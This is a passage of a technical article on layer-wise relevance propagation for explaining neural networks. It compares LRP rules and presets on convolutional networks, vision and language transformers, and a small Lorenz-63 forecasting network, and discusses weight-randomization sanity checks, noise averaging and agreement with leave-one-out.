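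Suppose the network distinguishes two breeds of dog, one by its ears and the other by its coat. Both breeds get their 5 units from the left side, but from different channels. If the convolutional layers have fully converged, both maps give 3 to the ears and 2 to the coat. The maps locate the dog correctly but can't show why the network chose one breed over the other.

This helps explain why composites did so well on Pascal VOC and in the test with circles and squares. Neither test requires a map to separate two kinds of evidence at the same position.

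The arrangement helps less on ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer. Just before that layer, the network averages each channel over a 7 by 7 grid, so the gradient is the same at every position. A few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix relevance across most of the grid. Sixt and colleagues found that the composites did not prevent convergence across the whole image on ResNet-50. EpsilonPlus is therefore likely to give less class information on a ResNet than on VGG-16.

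Other repairs, such as contrastive LRP, have the same limit. Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class, which makes the differences easier to see. But if the two maps are nearly proportional, little remains. Sixt and colleagues concluded that the method does not resolve the convergence problem.

They did not test the gamma rule. Its negative shares could slow convergence in EpsilonGammaBox, but raising γ to get a smoother map must weaken this effect, because the rule approaches z-plus as γ grows.

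### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced weight-randomization tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The tester replaces learned weights with random ones, explains the same image again and compares the two maps. One version randomizes the whole network, another randomizes the layers cumulatively, and a third randomizes one layer at a time while leaving the others intact.

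For the model $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so any change to the weights changes the explanation. A method whose map stays the same when the network's weights are randomized can't help anyone debug the original network. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

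Sixt and colleagues randomized the weights of VGG-16 from the last layer to the first. The maps from uniform z-plus stayed almost the same, with an SSIM close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had been randomized. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed every sign, so they also computed each similarity with the sign flipped and kept the higher value. That choice makes sense when testing for rank 1, which allows the sign to flip, but someone looking at a red and blue heatmap would notice the reversal.

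The composites' maps changed on VGG-16, but the structure of the image remained visible, and the randomization seemed only to rescale parts of it. This is what we would expect from the example with two breeds, since random dense layers can move relevance from one animal to the other but not between an animal's ears and its coat.

Gradient-based methods usually react much more strongly. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized an Inception network and measured the rank correlation between the old and new maps for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image. The correlation fell close to zero after they randomized only the last layer, and it stayed there. The maps depended on the weights in some way, but the correlation would also be near zero if both maps were mostly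 noise.

### The case against ranking methods by this test

Binder and colleagues make this objection in their 2022 paper. Most of them had helped develop LRP, and they were responding partly to proposals to discard methods that do badly under randomization.

The first experiment was a perturbation test of faithfulness on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. It blurred the 30 most relevant regions of each photograph one by one. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients. The order was roughly reversed under weight randomization.

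Part of their explanation is that SSIM rewards noise. For each patch, it multiplies a factor that compares the average values by a factor that compares the patterns:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in the patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C_2$ is 0.01, a covariance of 0.8 gives a factor of 0.80, while a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. Two unrelated noise maps have an expected covariance of 0, so a method that draws pixels at random would get an almost perfect score, and a shattered gradient benefits in the same way.

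Randomizing the upper layers doesn't change everything that a faithful map should show. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on that patch. Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16 by randomizing everything above layer 12. They used a composite with the box rule at the input, gamma falling from 1 to 0.01 through the convolutional layers, and LRP-0 in the dense layers. The outlines of a fish and a golf flagstick were still visible, while the grass and the surface of a lake remained irrelevant.

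Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron has two equally large groups of inputs, with every activation in one group at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the weights are random and centred on zero, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger group is about 3%, according to a theorem by Binder and colleagues. Randomising the weights changes the output, but it still depends mostly on the same inputs.

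Skip connections preserve even more of the original signal. When Binder and colleagues randomized a convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated with the original ones because much of the signal bypassed that layer. They used LRP to divide the explanation between the two branches, and found that the part from the randomized branch changed a lot, while the larger part from the skip connection hardly changed. A completely different map would therefore have misrepresented the randomized network.

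These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when a change in the weights alters the network's behaviour. They recommend using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization has an effect. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), by Yona and Greenfeld, adds that the outcome depends on the data and the task. Even guided backpropagation passed their modified version of the test on custom tasks in which another object in the image determined the label.

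The reply is not enough to defend uniform z-plus, because Sixt and colleagues also found almost identical maps for different classes in the intact network, where no weights had been randomized. The faithfulness experiment doesn't contradict that result. It covers the regions a map marks and measures the change in one class's score, so a map that always marks the main object can do well even if it would mark the same regions for every other class.

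### Averaging maps over noisy copies

Averaging the explanations of many altered copies of an image also gives a steadier map. SmoothGrad averages gradients and SmoothLRP averages LRP maps, both over copies with random noise added. Researchers in medical imaging also average over copies with different colours, since the staining of a tissue sample can vary without changing the diagnosis.

In their 2025 analysis of such averages, Binder and colleagues calculated how widely a single relevance value can vary. If the starting relevance is 1 and the network has $n$ layers, the width of the range for the alpha-beta rule is at most

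$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \beta = 0 \\ 2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1} & \text{if } \beta > 0 \end{cases}$$

This formula doesn't include the size of the weights, because each fraction in the rule lies between 0 and 1. The corresponding bound for the gradient includes the product of the weight norms of all the layers, which can be very large. Binder and colleagues say that the constants for the epsilon rule also depend on the weights. For the gamma rule, the bound applies only if γ is large enough to keep the denominators away from zero.

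The range determines how many copies guarantee a reliable average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $m$ independent copies will be within $t$ of its long-run value with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{(\text{range})^2}{2t^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For z-plus, 185 copies are enough to get within 0.1 with 95% probability, but that tolerance isn't much help for a photograph with 50,176 pixels, where the average pixel's share is about 0.00002. For β = 1 and 16 layers, the range is about 3.2 billion, so the guarantee has no practical value. The theory does show that large weights alone can't make alpha-beta averages converge slowly. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for both the gradient and LRP, so the two differ in the constants.

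Binder and colleagues suggest that this independence from the weights explains why LRP maps change so little under randomization. It can be only part of the reason, because the formula only limits how large the relevance can get, and two maps within that limit could still highlight completely different pixels.

The experiments by Binder and colleagues are more informative about actual stability. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they made two sets of altered copies, averaged the maps within each set, and measured the distance between the two averages. With added noise and 100 copies per set, the distance on ResNet-50 was 338 times as large for Gradient×Input as for z-plus. But Gradient×Input maps may contain larger numbers, which would increase the distance, so they repeated the comparison after scaling each average to the same overall size. The table shows the median distance for Gradient×Input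 divided by the median distance for each LRP rule, so values above 1 favour LRP.

| Network | Z-plus (β = 0) | Alpha-beta (β = 1) | Gamma (γ = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 8.7 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| SwinV2-T | 8.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

Z-plus is clearly more stable than Gradient×Input on all three networks, and it is also much more stable than β = 1. The advantage of β = 1 nearly disappears when the copies differ in colour and contrast instead of noise. With 100 such copies, its ratio is 0.9 on EfficientNetV2-S and 1.1 on ResNet-50. On the vision transformer SwinV2-T, the gamma rule is less stable than Gradient×Input whether the copies differ in noise or in colour and contrast.

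The stability of z-plus under noise isn't purely an advantage, because it may come from the same convergence that removes class information from the map. Noise in the image changes the activations in the upper layers, but a map that hardly depends on those layers will hardly change with them. Averaging maps over noisy copies of the image can't restore the class information, because if the maps for two classes are almost the same for every copy, their averages will be almost the same too.

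These averaging results are all for uniform rules, so they don't measure the stability of any preset. On ResNet-50, EpsilonPlus differs from uniform z-plus only in the last layer, so its averages would probably settle almost as quickly. VGG-16 has three dense layers, and with Zennit's tiny epsilon their gradients can still jump between noisy copies. The z-plus layers below would smooth the details, but the balance between parts of the image could still shift, so averaging over noisy copies may be more useful on VGG-16.

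## Transformers, text models and small dense networks

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional image classifiers with ReLU activations. A preset will often run on other networks without an error, even when its assumptions don't hold.

### What the presets assume

The presets assign rules by layer type. In VGG-16, this is roughly the same as assigning them by depth, because the dense layers come last. This isn't true of transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers, because they have dense layers at every depth. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or square patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention module, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately.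 Both modules consist mainly of dense layers.

Activations can also be negative, because token vectors can have negative entries and common activation functions such as GELU let small negative values through. The gamma rule then sometimes has no effect. Suppose a neuron has inputs of −2 and 1 with weights of 2 and 5, so the contributions are −4 and 5. Both weights are positive, so the usual formula scales both contributions by the same factor, and the shares are the same as under LRP-0 for any γ. With γ = 0.25 and a relevance of 1, the generalized formula strengthens only the positive contribution, and the shares are about −1.8 and 2.8 instead of −4 and 5.

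Pixels have natural bounds for the box rule, but word vectors don't, because they come from a learned table. A user could take the smallest and largest values in each column of the table, but a vector of these extremes wouldn't correspond to any word. The flat rule is less of a problem here than in an ordinary dense network, where it produces a blank map. A language model's first dense layer processes each token separately, so the flat rule spreads relevance evenly within each token's vector without moving any between tokens, and users normally look only at each token's total.

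### A preset applied to a vision transformer

ViT-B-16, a standard image transformer, has one convolutional layer that converts patches of 16 by 16 pixels into vectors, followed by 12 blocks and a final dense layer that computes the class scores. Each block has six dense layers. Three compute the queries, keys and values for the attention module, one processes that module's output, and two make up the feed-forward module. The model therefore has 73 dense layers in total.

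EpsilonPlus would therefore apply epsilon 73 times and z-plus once. The only convolutional layer is also the first layer, so EpsilonGammaBox applies the box rule to it and gamma to no layer. EpsilonPlusFlat and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat become identical because they differ only in convolutional layers after the first. With Zennit's default constant, all of these presets amount to LRP-0 in every dense layer.

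The presets also have no rules for the operations between the dense layers. For each token, the attention module multiplies the query by the keys, uses the softmax function to convert the products into weights that sum to 1, and averages the values with these weights. In Zennit, an operation without a rule keeps its ordinary gradient. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the product is 2, but Gradient×Input assigns 2 to each factor, for a total of 4.

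Normalization layers, by contrast, lose almost all the relevance under Gradient×Input. They rescale each token's vector to a standard size, so doubling the vector leaves the output almost unchanged. The relevance that Gradient×Input assigns to the vector's entries therefore sums to nearly zero.

### Rules for attention and normalization

Two sets of rules deal with these operations. The older set, from Ali and colleagues (2022), is often called CP-LRP. It treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values and none reaches the queries or keys. This is equivalent to an earlier rule for products in recurrent networks, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

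*AttnLRP* instead divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors. In the example, the attention weight and the value each get 1, whereas CP-LRP gives the value all 2. The weight's share then has to pass back through the softmax. If the softmax has inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, the rule is

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \Big( R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}} \Big)$$

This is Gradient×Input applied to the softmax alone, and it doesn't conserve relevance. With inputs of 1 and 0, the softmax outputs are about 0.73 and 0.27. If those outputs have relevances of 0.5 and 0.1, the inputs receive only 0.06 and 0. *AttnLRP* justifies the loss by treating the remainder as a bias, since the softmax gives equal non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. Two alternatives that force conservation produced relevances of around $10^{15}$ in an example with Llama 2, a language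 model.

Both methods treat the scale of a normalization layer as a constant and pass relevance through activation functions unchanged. A uniform epsilon rule approximates Gradient×Input in a ReLU network, but not when relevance passes unchanged through an activation such as GELU. For example, GELU turns −1 into about −0.16. LRP in effect treats this as multiplication by 0.16, while the slope of GELU at −1 is about −0.08, which has the opposite sign. A poor result for Gradient×Input on a transformer is therefore not evidence against uniform epsilon.

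These rules apply to individual operations, many of which are not separate modules in the code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a version of LRP that runs on the graph of operations the software records to compute gradients, so it can handle a product or sum that the programmer never declared as a layer.

### Vision transformers need more than epsilon

For vision transformers, the researchers behind AttnLRP searched for a composite. They divided the layers into groups by their role and tried epsilon, z-plus, gamma and alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1, although not every rule in every group. The best combination was the same for AttnLRP and CP-LRP:

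| Layers in the vision transformer | Rule |
|---|---|
| Convolutional patch layer | gamma, γ = 0.25 |
| Feed-forward layers and other dense layers outside attention | gamma, γ = 0.05 |
| Query, key and value layers | epsilon |
| Attention output layer | epsilon |

Epsilon was clearly best in the attention output layer. In the query, key and value layers, gamma did about as well as epsilon, but its results varied more at the low end.

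*AttnLRP* tested the composite on 3,200 ImageNet photographs by setting pixels to zero, once starting with the least relevant and once starting with the most relevant. The score is the difference between the network's average outputs in the two runs.

| Rules on ViT-B-16 | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP, uniform epsilon | 4.98 | 2.45 | 2.53 |
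| AttnLRP, uniform epsilon | 5.22 | 2.42 | 2.79 |
| CP-LRP, composite | 7.59 | 1.53 | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, composite | 7.67 | 1.48 | 6.19 |

The published results list 5.22 and 2.42 the other way round, but only this order gives the reported positive difference.

The composite more than doubles the score, while the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP changes it by at most 0.26. With CP-LRP, the composite raises the score from 4.96 to 6.97 on the larger ViT-L-16 and from 4.07 to 5.99 on ViT-L-32. These results are some of the strongest perturbation evidence for mixing rules, and the improvement appears in both removal orders.

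This comparison is not evidence for the toolkit presets, which would use epsilon in all the feed-forward layers. These layers can't be distinguished from the attention layers by type, so the user has to assign the rules by name. The comparison also changed the rules for the patch layer and the feed-forward layers at the same time. The patch layer's rule can only redistribute relevance within a patch, but the test removes individual pixels, so some of the gain may come from that rule.

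The composite was selected with the same kind of test that produced its score, so the score probably favours it somewhat. *AttnLRP* warns that other models may need different values of γ. The value of 0.05 is for the generalized formula, so it can't be compared directly with the much larger values that Binder and colleagues needed for SwinV2-T.

For the softmax, a z-plus version of the rule did better in the search than blocking relevance. The z-plus version takes more computation for a small gain, so *AttnLRP* recommends bypassing the softmax on standard vision transformers when speed matters.

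### Is uniform epsilon enough for text?

In language models, *AttnLRP* uses epsilon in every dense layer. The paper explains that the heatmaps had no visible noise, unlike those for vision transformers, perhaps because text is made of discrete units. It reports no experiment with gamma on text, so its results show that uniform epsilon can work well, but not that it beats a composite.

Text heatmaps might also look cleaner because users add up the thousands of entries in each token's vector, which cancels some noise. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gradient×Input also benefits from the summing and still does badly. In a perturbation test of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text, Gradient×Input scored 0.18, CP-LRP 7.85 and AttnLRP 10.93. On IMDB film reviews, the three methods scored 0.12, 1.72 and 2.50.

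Both LRP methods used the same rule in the dense layers, so the gap between them comes from the other operations. Replacing CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's in the attention modules alone raised the Wikipedia score from 7.85 to 9.49. The rest of the gain came from the feed-forward modules, where Llama 2 multiplies the outputs of two dense layers. Mixtral 8x7b also uses a softmax to choose between several feed-forward modules. In a question-answering test on that model, the most relevant token was part of the answer in 50% of cases with CP-LRP and 96% with AttnLRP. The rule for this extra softmax accounted for 18 percentage points of the gain.

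Arras and colleagues found a less consistent pattern in a grammar test. The model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the explanation was meant to highlight the verb's subject. Their dataset has about 29,000 real sentences, and they scored explanations only for correct predictions. The table shows how often at least one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject.

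| Model | Gradient×Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2% | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| BERT-large | 21.2% | 56.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 26.2% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 32.1% | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.5% | 69.0% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.7% | 74.7% | 88.5% |

AttnLRP does better on BERT and Llama, but CP-LRP does better on both GPT-2 models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar components. The test assumes that the models rely on the subject, but a model could also get the right form from another word. Even so, both LRP methods do far better than Gradient×Input, which does no better than random relevance on GPT-2 small.

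They also state that epsilon works well for language, while other rules suit convolutional layers better. A user who accepts this needs no preset for the dense layers. With a negligible epsilon, the ordinary gradient handles them correctly, so the software only has to modify the non-linear operations. Arras and colleagues implemented AttnLRP this way and made it about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

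*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same shortcut to explain forecasting models, citing its efficiency and simplicity. These are practical reasons for using epsilon and don't rest on a comparison with other rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) looks beyond the choice of rule for improvement and identifies relevance for a token's position as what explanations of transformers lack.

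### Comparison with leaving out one token

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) questions whether AttnLRP's extra rules help. It compares LRP with leave-one-out importance, the change in the output when one token is removed. Leave-one-out requires a separate run for each token, so if the two methods agreed, a single LRP pass could replace it with much less computation.

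Their first objection is that dividing relevance equally between the factors of a product makes the explanation depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it computes 2 × 3 first, the 4 gets a relevance of 12, and the 2 and the 3 split the other 12 equally. If it computes 3 × 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Yet the function is the same, and removing any factor changes the output by 24 in both cases.

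Two small digit classifiers, trained to test this objection, had attention but no softmax and computed the same function in different orders. Their AttnLRP maps correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. The objection is correct, but its practical importance for ordinary transformers is unclear, because the softmax normally sits between the two products and a programmer can't simply change their order. LRP also depends on how a network is written in other cases, which is why users canonize batch normalization.

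The second objection is that the softmax rule relies on a linear approximation of the softmax, which can be poor when removing a token changes the attention weights a lot. You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which bypasses the softmax, on BERT-base models trained to classify the sentiment of short film-review excerpts (SST) and full reviews (IMDB).

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Perturbation score, SST | Perturbation score, IMDB |
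|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Bypassing the softmax more than doubles the correlation on SST but barely changes it on IMDB. You et al. suggest that features in longer texts are more correlated. On the perturbation scores, which again compare the two removal orders, AttnLRP does better on SST and CP-LRP does better on IMDB.

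Leave-one-out itself has the lowest perturbation score of the three on both datasets. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "moving", removing either word alone may hardly change the prediction, although removing both would change it. A method can therefore correlate poorly with leave-one-out and still rank the words well. The SST result is a good reason to prefer CP-LRP for estimating the effect of removing one token, but it doesn't show which method explains the prediction better.

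The most relevant finding for composites is that bypassing the softmax in only some of BERT's 12 layers gave the highest correlation on both datasets. Bypassing it helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's softmax rule could be better in the earlier ones. This suggests a transformer composite that varies the attention rule with depth and keeps epsilon in the dense layers. So far the evidence comes from only one architecture, and the differences on IMDB are small.

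### A dense network with three inputs

A small dense network needs much simpler treatment. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained one to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that is a standard example of chaos in weather science. The network takes the system's three variables and predicts their values a short time later. It has three hidden layers with ReLU activations and an output layer, and its forecasts are almost perfect.

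Higgs and colleagues' main LRP configuration uses epsilon with a constant of 0.1 in every layer. This is a natural choice because the network has no convolutional layers to treat differently, and gradient shattering should be mild with only four layers of weights. Uniform epsilon also did well on the graph network of similar depth. The inputs are standardized, so zero is a variable's average, and a variable near its average gets little relevance. They consider this reasonable, since such a variable does little to move the forecast away from the average forecast.

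The study tested two simple mixtures, which replaced epsilon with z-plus or gamma in the second-to-last layer, but it did not test a toolkit preset. It compared the results with references computed directly from the equations. The reference that matches LRP multiplies each variable by the forecast's true sensitivity to it, so it is a physical version of Gradient×Input.

Uniform epsilon and the gamma mixture agreed well with this reference, and both had a correlation of 0.95 with the network's Gradient×Input. For the z-plus mixture, that correlation fell to 0.68, although only one layer's rule had changed. Higgs and colleagues warn that favouring positive contributions can distort a forecast's balance between opposing physical effects. The test shows that adding z-plus to a small regression network can change the explanation considerably, but not that epsilon is best in general, because the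 reference favours rules that resemble Gradient×Input.

The presets would offer little here, since EpsilonPlus and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 would both reduce to uniform epsilon with a much smaller constant.
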